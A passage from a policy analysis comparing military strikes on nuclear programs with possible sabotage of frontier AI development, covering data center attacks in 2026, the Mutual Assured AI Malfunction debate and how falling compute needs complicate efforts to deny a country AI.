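| Norway, 1942 to 1944 | Yes | No, Germany had seized the plant | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bushehr, from 1984 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Osirak, 1981 | For plutonium only | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | Partly | No | No | Not known |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Reactor almost finished, no known separation plant | Reactor only | Permanent |
| Natanz, from about 2007 | No | No | Partly | Yes | 1 year |
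| Iran, 2025 | No | No | No | Plants, but not all the uranium | 2 years |

A single choke point is the feature most clearly linked to a long delay, but choke points don't last. The Washington Institute once identified the conversion plant at Isfahan as the key point in Iran's enrichment program, and expected attacks on such points to delay a bomb by "at least a few years." By the time Israel and the United States bombed the plant in 2025, Iran already had about nine tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. A choke point may also have a substitute that the target hasn't adopted. Germany depended on Vemork partly because it had chosen heavy water to slow neutrons, while the Americans used graphite.

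Losing a foreign supplier sets a nuclear program back only if no other supplier replaces it. France would not rebuild Osirak on Iraq's terms, but Iraq later bought weapons equipment abroad, including, according to Reiter, a Japanese high-speed camera and a German X-ray machine for studying explosions. Being exposed as a supplier also matters less to a country like North Korea, which had little reputation to protect, than to one like France.

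An early strike hits a program before it has stockpiles and trained staff. In her brief for International Security, Braut-Hegghammer expects mixed results from striking a country partway to making its own bomb material. She thinks countries that have just started are the most likely to give up. That fits Syria but not Iraq, which spent far more on its program after the 1981 raid than before.

Good intelligence seems necessary for a long delay, but it is not enough. The attackers at Vemork and the developers of Stuxnet both knew their targets in great detail, and neither operation delayed a bomb by much.

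The strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar both come close to meeting all four conditions but had very different results. The best explanation is that Iraq could switch to enrichment, while Syria had no realistic alternative. Whether the target has an alternative probably matters at least as much as the four conditions.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide to the next one

Attackers presumably prefer targets they expect to destroy. Suppose a strike would delay five of 20 nuclear programs by six years and the other 15 by one year, for an average of a little over two years. If attackers can tell which five are vulnerable and strike only those, every past strike will have caused a six-year delay. A government that expects the same from bombing one of the remaining programs will get only one year. Iran in 2025 may be an example. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack there was unlikely to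 work because Iran's plants were dispersed and it had the people to rebuild them.

The rejected strikes complicate this explanation. American officials expected to gain four or five years in China and "many years" in North Korea, more than most real attacks seem to have gained. They held back largely because they feared the consequences. Attackers may care as much about low risk as about a long delay, which is hard to reconcile with the statistical finding that retaliation does not deter them. The forecasts were never tested, however, and may have been too optimistic.

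Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Governments tend to attack the programs that frighten them most, often after diplomacy has failed, and the governments running those programs may be the most determined to continue. A similar bias makes agreements look more effective than they are, because the governments that sign them are the ones most willing to stop.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows when the country would have had a bomb without the attack. Evidence about this usually improves once the government has fallen. German accounts after the war showed that Vemork had not been feeding a bomb project. According to Reiter, Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, disclosed in 2004 that pipes leading to the Osirak reactor had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to fix. Syria's new government led inspectors to the fuel rods. The later evidence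 lowered estimates of the delay in Germany and Iraq, while in Syria it showed that Israel had hit a reactor close to completion. Iran's government is still in power, so estimates of the delay from the attacks there could still rise or fall considerably.

### What theory predicts when intelligence is imperfect

Formal models of preventive war start from a commitment problem. A government may promise never to threaten its rival with a future bomb, but the rival can't hold it to that promise once it has the bomb, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who point out that dangerous shifts in power nearly always come from a decision to arm quickly, not from uneven economic growth. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s without building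 powerful militaries or nuclear weapons.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack would deter a government from starting a nuclear program if its rival could see every step toward a bomb, because the government would know that starting meant being attacked. If it can work in secret, the government may start anyway, hoping to hide the program until it can reveal a finished bomb. Its rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion.

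The model also implies that better weapons can lead to more mistaken attacks. Suppose a rival's bomb would harm a state five times as much as carrying out an attack would. An attack that is certain to work is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival has a secret program exceeds 20 percent. If the attack works only half the time, the chance has to exceed 40 percent. A state with more effective forces can therefore justify attacking on weaker evidence, and will more often attack a country that has no secret program, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

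Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time to the analysis. In their model, one state can invest in a weapons program while a rival receives incomplete information about its effort and progress. If the two can't make a deal, the rival waits until the bomb seems close and then attacks. How fast the program advances and when the rival finds out depend on chance, so the model produces bombs completed without warning, crises over suspected progress and wars fought by mistake. Bas and Coe argue that progress and intelligence estimates explain most real confrontations better than the factors in earlier studies. The two approaches may be compatible, since hostility could determine who is willing to attack and progress could determine when.

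A state watching a rival's program has reason to wait, because many programs fail without any attack. But waiting conflicts with the finding that early strikes gain the most time, since by the time a bomb looks close, the target may have a stockpile and several plants, as Iran did. Osirak and al-Kibar were unusual because Israel struck each reactor before it started up, fairly late in its construction but early in the effort to build a bomb.

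In the model, slowing programs or watching them more closely can also encourage a government to start one. If sabotage keeps a program slow, its enemies can safely leave it alone for longer, which makes the early years less risky for the government pursuing it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* notes that a policy meant to discourage one government may therefore encourage another. This effect is theoretical and would be hard to detect in so few cases.

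Bas and Coe also modeled agreements. They conclude that states make deals either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to offer more, and the threat of immediate conflict backs them up. The 1994 agreement with North Korea looks like a late deal, since the United States offered two reactors and fuel oil and held a strike plan in reserve. A government that expects such terms later has a reason to refuse a less generous deal now. Generosity to one country may therefore persuade the next to hold out, which is a problem for anyone who would rather negotiate than bomb.

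### Whether repeated strikes can keep a country from the bomb

Supporters of repeated strikes expect each one to delay the program by a year or two and count on something else to end it. History News Network describes Osirak this way, saying the raid did not change Saddam's mind but delayed Iraq until the 1991 war interrupted the program. The Washington Institute argued in 2008 that preventive action against Iran should count as a success if it led Iran to stop the dangerous parts of its program, regardless of how many buildings were destroyed. *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (Eisenstadt 2025) argues that continued exposure to spies, sabotage and bombing strengthens those Iranians who would rather hedge than build, since hedging is safer when a bomb project is likely to be caught.

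To show what this strategy requires, the table gives the chance that a political change ends the program for good before an attempt succeeds. It assumes that the target makes a new attempt every four years, that one undetected attempt is enough for a bomb, and that there is some chance of such a political change each year.

| Chance of catching each attempt | 2% yearly chance of political change | 5% yearly chance | 10% yearly chance |
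|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 53% | 72% |
| 90% | 46% | 69% | 84% |
| 99% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

An attacker that misses one attempt in ten can therefore have fairly good odds if the government it faces is fragile, but it has to catch almost every attempt if the government is stable. The calculation assumes that both chances are fixed, which critics of repeated strikes doubt.

The chance of catching an attempt is likely to fall, because the target learns from each strike how to survive the next. After Osirak, according to Reiter, Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to construct buildings whose walls would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame they could quickly rebuild on. Iraq also dispersed its program, and in 1991 the coalition missed much of it. Bombing can also end inspections, as it did in Iran. Braut-Hegghammer says that a strike can create a false sense of security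 abroad while the program continues underground, and she does not consider repeated strikes a lasting solution.

It is less clear how strikes affect the chance of political change. A bombing campaign might bring down a weak government or rally people behind it. It might also prevent a deal. Braut-Hegghammer points out that Iran, Iraq and Libya all at some point offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with Washington. But an offer only starts a negotiation, and Libya placed its largest centrifuge order around the time it was making its offer.

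Each strike also exposes the attacker to more retaliation, sometimes years later. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* treats Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Dimona as retaliation for the Osirak strike ten years earlier. Iraq was also firing missiles at Israeli cities in that war, so it might have aimed at the reactor even if Israel had never bombed Osirak. Some countries could retaliate so heavily that even one strike would be too dangerous. The American general Gary Luck warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's reactor as Israel had bombed Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south."

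Iraq and Syria are the best evidence that an attack can buy time, but the attackers did not cause the events that stopped either country from trying again, and other attackers can't count on similar luck. Saddam invaded Kuwait nine years after the Osirak raid, and Syria's civil war began three and a half years after the strike on al-Kibar. In 2026 the United States and Israel went further and killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the war, but nearly nine months later his successors were still in power and still refusing to let inspectors see the uranium.

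## How AI development differs from a nuclear program as a target

Attacks gained the most time against nuclear programs that relied on a single facility and had nothing to replace it with. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, also relies on a few facilities that would be very hard to replace. But most of these are outside the countries an attacker would want to stop, and the AI system those countries are trying to make is a computer file.

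### What frontier AI needs

A company trains a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts enormous amounts of text and other data well. It then trains the model further on particular tasks, such as programming. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, which supply the computing power, or compute. The company needs more chips afterwards to run the model for its customers. It also needs good algorithms, the methods by which a model learns, and engineers who can keep such a large training run going.

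The chips sit in data centers that use a lot of electricity. The Emirati company G42 is leading work on a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). That is 200 times the heat output of a reactor like Syria's at al-Kibar.

The table compares the two kinds of program on the points that mattered in the nuclear cases.

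| | Nuclear weapons program | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choke points | Reactors, conversion and enrichment plants, mostly at home | Chip factories and lithography machines, mostly abroad |
| Visibility | Reactors are hard to hide, centrifuges easy | Large data centers are hard to hide, but their use is not |
| Rebuild time | Years | Weeks to about two years, if the owner can get chips |
| Knowledge | Small, partly secret teams | Many companies, universities and published papers |
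| Civilian use | Enrichment level and inspections help separate it | Same chips, often the same models |
| Builders | One government | Several companies in at least two countries |
| Retaliation | The states attacked had no nuclear weapons | The leading states have them |
| A second copy | Needs its own fissile material | Costs almost nothing |

### The comparison point by point

A company can build a data center in many places, but very few suppliers sell the best chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. A supply chain this concentrated would have been a good target in Iraq or Syria. Destroying this one would cut off most of the world's supply, probably including the attacker's own, and would mean attacking Taiwan or the Netherlands instead of the rival.

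Governments can use the same choke point without destroying anything, by refusing to sell chips. Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, trains its AI model on Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. Russia has no developed industry for making such chips, according to *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a summary of a Moscow Times report in the Serbian tabloid Kurir. However, export controls work slowly because the chips a country already owns keep running for years. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent similarly remained useful after Iran lost its enrichment plants.

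Data centers are much easier to find than centrifuges. Mike Chapple, an IT professor quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), calls them massive and hard to hide. The Emirati campus would use as much power as 25,000 of the small centrifuge plants that Habib described. But a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips in a building are training a dangerous new model or running a shopping site. At Yongbyon, Hecker recognized an enrichment plant as soon as he saw the centrifuges. A visitor to a data center would see much the same racks of chips in either case, and would need to know what software they were running to tell the difference.

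Rebuilding a data center is usually quicker than rebuilding a reactor. Syria spent about six years on its al-Kibar reactor, while companies put up large data centers in a year or two and sometimes in months. A company may not have to rebuild if it can move the work to chips elsewhere. Developers also save the model repeatedly during training, so if they keep a copy off site and the building is destroyed, they lose only the training done since the last save. The chips take longest to replace if the owner can't readily buy more.

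Knowledge about AI has spread much further than knowledge about nuclear weapons. Israel could name eleven people who held a large part of Iran's weapons expertise, whereas AI researchers publish many of their methods and move between competing companies. Running the largest training projects still takes some tacit knowledge that only a few companies have. But if one of those companies lost its leading engineers, the main effect would be that it fell behind rivals who know nearly as much.

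Inspectors can tell civilian uranium from bomb material by measuring its enrichment, but no comparable measurement distinguishes civilian from military AI. The data centers used for AI also serve banks, shops and government offices, so an attack on one would also harm them.

Each of the bombed nuclear programs belonged to a single government. Several American and Chinese companies work at or near the frontier of AI, so destroying one company's data centers would let another take the lead. An attacker who wanted to slow the whole field would have to strike data centers belonging to many owners, in at least two countries that could respond with nuclear weapons. The closest nuclear precedent, the Soviet threat against a nuclear-armed China in 1969, did not lead to a strike.

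### Copying the weights

A state that has made enough uranium for one bomb must repeat nearly all the work to make enough for a second, but a finished AI model can simply be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second transfers it in about 13 minutes. An attacker who destroys the building where the model was trained therefore destroys only one copy.

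Other copies of a model may exist in backups, at companies that run it for customers, and with thieves. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy say they think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If somebody erased every closed model, people could therefore still use models roughly as good as the best of four months earlier.

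The four-month gap is an average, and open models may do less well in practice than on the tests used to compare them. The gap would grow if the companies behind the open models stopped publishing or could no longer get chips, but nobody can recall the weights already published.

A copied model still needs chips to run. A few servers can run one copy of a large model, but running thousands of copies to do research takes a data center. Destroying compute therefore limits what a state can do with a model even if the model survives. The weights also preserve some of their makers' skill. Bomb designers had to train successors in person, while anyone with the weights and the chips to run them can use the model's programming ability, including to help build the next model.

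### The data centers attacked in 2026

Amazon confirmed that on 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, drones directly struck two of its commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon ran US military work there, a claim Amazon would not discuss.

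Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, set some distance apart, so that the region can keep working if it loses one. The Emirati region lost two of its three zones, and banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages. The Bahrain region went completely offline after further damage in April. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

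A second series of attacks began in October, when Ukraine hit three Yandex data centers in four days. Russia had by then been striking Ukrainian data centers for about a month. Later in October, drones hit data centers belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VK, one each. The sites hit that month held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to Kurir.

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
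|---|---|---|
| First strike | 1 March 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| Sites damaged | Two in the UAE, two in Bahrain | Three of its five |
| Service | Bahrain and parts of the UAE still down in late October | Key cloud services back on 23 October |
| Data lost for good | Whatever customers kept only in Bahrain or one UAE zone | 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data |

Yandex opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Yandex told customers the emergency had ended on 18 November, six weeks after the first strike. Amazon could send its customers to another of its 39 regions around the world, so it had less reason to hurry back into a war zone. In the nuclear cases too, the time a target needs to recover depends heavily on how badly it wants the lost facility back.

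The data losses also show how much backups matter. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), the customers who permanently lost data in Yandex's cloud had no backups on the platform, while those who used its backup tools lost nothing. A company that has spent a fortune training a model would presumably keep backups.

The effect of the attacks on Russian AI is less certain. Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers were at the first site, and the third was in Vladimir, which drones hit on 11 October. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished an article based on interviews with computing specialists, which concluded that all three had probably suffered serious damage and that replacing the chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex announced that the machines were undamaged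 and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would continue training models (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)).

Yandex had reason to reassure its customers and investors, and no outsider seems to have checked its claim. But the specialists wrote within a week of the strikes, without having seen the machines. Early estimates of damage to Iran's enrichment plants were unreliable for much the same reason. If Yandex is right, the attacks interrupted its AI training for weeks or perhaps a few months.

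Yandex's supercomputers are also small. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) gives their peak speeds, which add up to about 70 petaflops. At the A100's rated speed, that implies fewer than 4,000 chips, whereas leading American companies train on clusters of 100,000 or more newer chips. Yandex could move its machines in under three weeks, but nobody could move a 5-gigawatt campus that quickly, so an attack on a frontier developer might do more lasting damage.

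Judging by the attackers' statements, neither set of attacks was meant to keep a country from having AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Ukrainian strikes a "tit-for-tat response" to Russia's, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Both sets of attacks took place during wars, so they are weak evidence of how a country at peace would react.

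Iran's strikes on data centers did not stop investment in the Gulf. By late October, construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects there, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed some deliveries. Iran has renewed its threats, and the Emirates are considering splitting the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of sites across the country. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground. Amazon had planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so losing a few buildings in the Gulf hardly affected its total capacity.

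### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal for using such attacks to restrain AI development, predates all of them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this standoff and should work to keep it stable.

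Their argument starts from the claim that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, would threaten every state that didn't have it. If its builder kept control of it, the builder might invent weapons that made other countries' nuclear forces useless. If the builder lost control, everyone would be in danger. They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research on their successors without human help. If this sped up progress tenfold, a rival who started six months later would trail by five years' worth of ordinary progress, so even a small lead could become decisive.

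The next premise is that states facing such a threat will act rather than wait. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But Washington decided against it. The example shows that leaders will consider preventive attacks, but it is weak evidence that they will carry them out.

MAIM also requires that sabotage be fairly easy. The paper describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities. It compares the covert stage to Stuxnet. The comparison fits in one way, because training results are hard to predict and a model weakened by sabotage could look like bad luck, as the broken centrifuges did at Natanz. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center underground to protect it would take three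 to five times as long and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

The attacks of 2026 support part of this premise, since cheap drones reached large commercial data centers in several countries. But damaging a data center is easier than delaying the work done there, and even Stuxnet caused little delay.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state will make a bid for dominance if every state knows that its rivals can and will sabotage one. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they want states to use the time to agree on inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. In the meantime, they want states to spell out the escalation ladder, build large data centers away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union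 agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. The 2026 attacks are pushing governments to protect their data centers instead. Ukraine and the Emirates have good reasons to bury or scatter their computers, but if the leading AI powers did the same, they could suspect each other of preparing a bid for dominance.

### The critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that it would deter anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's governance team objects that the warning would come too late. Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research as the red line, but MIRI argues that by then a state may be so close to a decisive advantage that its rivals have no time to notice and respond. This resembles a very short nuclear breakout time, except that inspectors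 can measure uranium, while AI developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also improve considerably after its main training ends.

Red lines are hard to set even if progress is slow, because AI systems take over research gradually and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami. Drawing the line earlier doesn't help much, because a model built to be better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, so banning one would mean banning the other. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

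Wildeford and Delaney worry most about escalation. The United States warned in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government that wanted to sabotage an American AI project would have to consider the risk of nuclear war. It might prefer to risk American superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger and certainty about who attacked. They conclude that AI sabotage lacks four of these features and that the other three are doubtful.

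Wildeford and Delaney and MIRI also question whether sabotage would achieve enough. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centers or move its training elsewhere. MIRI notes that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's team has followed, the American and Chinese players often slow each other's AI projects through sabotage, but spying, hacking and bombing have not yet stopped the projects. The sample of games is small, but the result matches most of the nuclear record. MIRI argues that a determined government will keep going if success would bring permanent dominance and sabotage only delays it.

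### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder would at least make their behavior more predictable. This is a fair point against critics who don't offer a safer way to run the race.

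They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. A state practicing MAIM would attack before its rival had superintelligence, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike or certainty about who had carried out earlier sabotage. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. And they argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

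The last argument is only partly persuasive, because American ambiguity works when the threatened response would be devastating and everyone believes it is possible. Sabotage that delays a rival by a few months is a much weaker threat, and strengthening it means escalating toward the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

In September 2025, before the second war, Hendrycks and Khoja used the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program as an example of the kind of action they have in mind. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope the threat of sabotage will lead to an agreement on transparency, whereas the bombing of Iran ended inspections there.

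Delay may be worth more against an AI project than it was against Iran's nuclear program. Iran could lose a year and later regain everything it had lost, because no competitor was about to use that year against it. In a close race between two AI projects, a six-month delay might decide which one reaches automated research first. It would also let a rival catch up, leaving neither with a large advantage. If the weights leaked, the rival might catch up without sabotage. For this reason, one defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing weights as a form of sabotage. Theft may keep two powers level, but it leaves both with the technology.

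MIRI prefers to draw the red line much earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Chip factories and big data centers are far easier to watch than a research project, and an attacker would not have to judge how capable an unfinished model was. But states would have to give up some of AI's benefits or wait longer for them. They would also have to act years before anyone could prove there was a danger, the same problem that made early strikes on nuclear programs so hard to justify.

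## Whether a determined society could be denied AI permanently

A delay may be enough for an attacker who only wants to win a race, but the nuclear cases suggest that force can't permanently keep a rival from having advanced AI. Each attack gained a limited amount of time. The target kept its knowledge and often tried harder afterwards. An attacker who wants permanent denial therefore has to keep attacking indefinitely, unless something changes what the target wants.

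A determined society here means one whose leaders keep wanting AI and which still has working industry and trained engineers.

### The premises of the argument

The nuclear record is fairly good evidence that attacks gain only limited time. The strike on al-Kibar may have ended a program, though a civil war helped. No other attack with a usable estimate seems to have delayed a bomb by more than about five years. How far this carries over to AI depends on what the attacker destroys. A company can usually replace a data center within two years if it can get chips. Scrapping the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them might cause a much longer delay, but not a permanent one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a country might then need a decade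 or more to build what it needed.

Good evidence also supports the claim that targets keep their knowledge. Citrinowicz wrote of Iran that force can delay a program but "cannot erase nuclear knowledge from a determined state." Knowledge of AI is more widespread than nuclear knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A country that lost its few hundred best people would have plenty of others to train.

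Skills fade if nobody uses them. Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program decayed under inspections and sanctions between 1991 and 2003. A country that couldn't train a large model for thirty years would probably forget much of how to do it. It would then have to relearn this, but it could draw on everything people had published, so the loss of skill would lengthen the delay without making it permanent.

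A target that continues at its old pace after a strike will still succeed if nobody stops it again, so the argument holds whether or not the strike makes the target try harder. Iraq tried harder after 1981, and Syria apparently did not.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that denial can be permanent only if the attacks are repeated endlessly or the society changes its mind. Conquest is hardly a separate option, because the conqueror would have to stay or leave behind a government that didn't want the technology. Iraq from 1991 to 2003 is the nearest precedent, and keeping it disarmed took constant outside control. The exception is a society that no longer exists or is too badly damaged to support an industry, but no attack on a nuclear program did that much damage.

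The more often a target tries, the less likely a denier is to stop every attempt. If the denier catches each attempt with probability q, the chance of catching n in a row is qⁿ. At 90 percent, this falls below one half by the seventh attempt, and at 99 percent by the 69th. With a new attempt every two years, that is about 14 years at 90 percent and 138 years at 99 percent. For the denial to have a real chance of lasting forever, the chance of a miss has to keep shrinking toward zero, or the target has to stop trying. A single miss could be enough, because a target that finishes training a model can copy it.

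### Detecting, acting and rebuilding

Denial by repetition works only under this condition:

time to detect + time to act < rebuild time

To stop the program, the denier has to notice the rebuilding and attack again before the target finishes. The denier has slightly longer than the rebuilding takes, because the target then needs time to produce plutonium or train a model.

Syria's reactor took roughly six years to build. Israel needed more than five of those years to identify it and another six months to bomb it, so it destroyed the reactor with very little time to spare.

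A factory for advanced chips takes years to build. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, using machines from established suppliers. A country without access to those suppliers would have to develop its own lithography machines, which would probably take much longer. Chip factories are large and depend on equipment from a few firms, so a watchful government should notice a new one within months and would then have years to act.

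Attackers would have much less time to stop a data center than a nuclear facility. A company can build a data center in two years or less, and finding out what its chips are doing takes longer than spotting the building. If the chips survive an attack, their owner may not need a new building. Yandex says it moved its supercomputers to other sites within three weeks, so an attacker who destroyed buildings but missed the chips might have only weeks to find them again.

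These comparisons are rough. How long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data center is an open research question, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025).

The time to act includes the time governments spend arguing. North Korea took months to let American inspectors into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. MIRI's draft treaty would give a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council called for an inspection, the member would have to open the site within 24 hours. No arms control body has had to work at that speed for decades on end.

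Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change, for example through better algorithms.

### How better algorithms tighten the task

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computation to train a model to a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. The study used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then compared models of different sizes within three families, each trained with one set of methods, to see how much extra computation alone improves a model. It attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The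 estimates range from no fall at all to fiftyfold a year, mainly because results differ widely among the three families.

Other estimates vary just as much. An older study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold each year, the figure MIRI's draft treaty uses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an interval of twofold to two-hundredfold.

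Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today. If that number falls threefold a year, it will be about 4 × 10²³ after five years (10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵). If it falls sixfold a year, it will be about 1.3 × 10²² after the same period.

The table converts this into a number of chips. It assumes a 100-day training run on Nvidia H100s, each running at 40 percent of its maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Today's 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100s. The last column shows when 16 would be enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters up to that size unmonitored.

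| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after 5 years | H100s for a 100-day run after 5 years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 700 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 120 | 7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | Less than 1 | 3 |

Chips also deliver more computation per dollar each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, so after five years the same money would buy almost four times as many operations.

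According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this forces inspectors to keep lowering the limit on what people may train at monitored sites, and a growing share of dangerous training fits on clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough for dangerous training, controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

The calculation is for a fixed level of capability. A society that trained a system at that level on 16 chips would still be far behind a rival with a million chips. That gap might satisfy a state that wants to stay ahead, but not one that thinks the system is too dangerous for anybody to have.

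### Whether a society without chips would keep improving

The table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however many chips the target has, but they would probably improve more slowly in a society with few. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, whereas the older study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

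They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Their overall rate is 2.1-fold a year, the top row of the table. A developer with little compute would gain much less from such innovations, and might not discover them because they look unimpressive in small experiments. However, Epoch AI points out that the result for large models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from experiments on tiny ones.

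Other evidence suggests that scarce compute would slow algorithmic progress less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations their inventors could have developed under various caps on compute. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, though fairly low ones might slow it somewhat. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier on limited hardware. Its developers still had thousands of chips, so the example is weak evidence about a society with hardly any.

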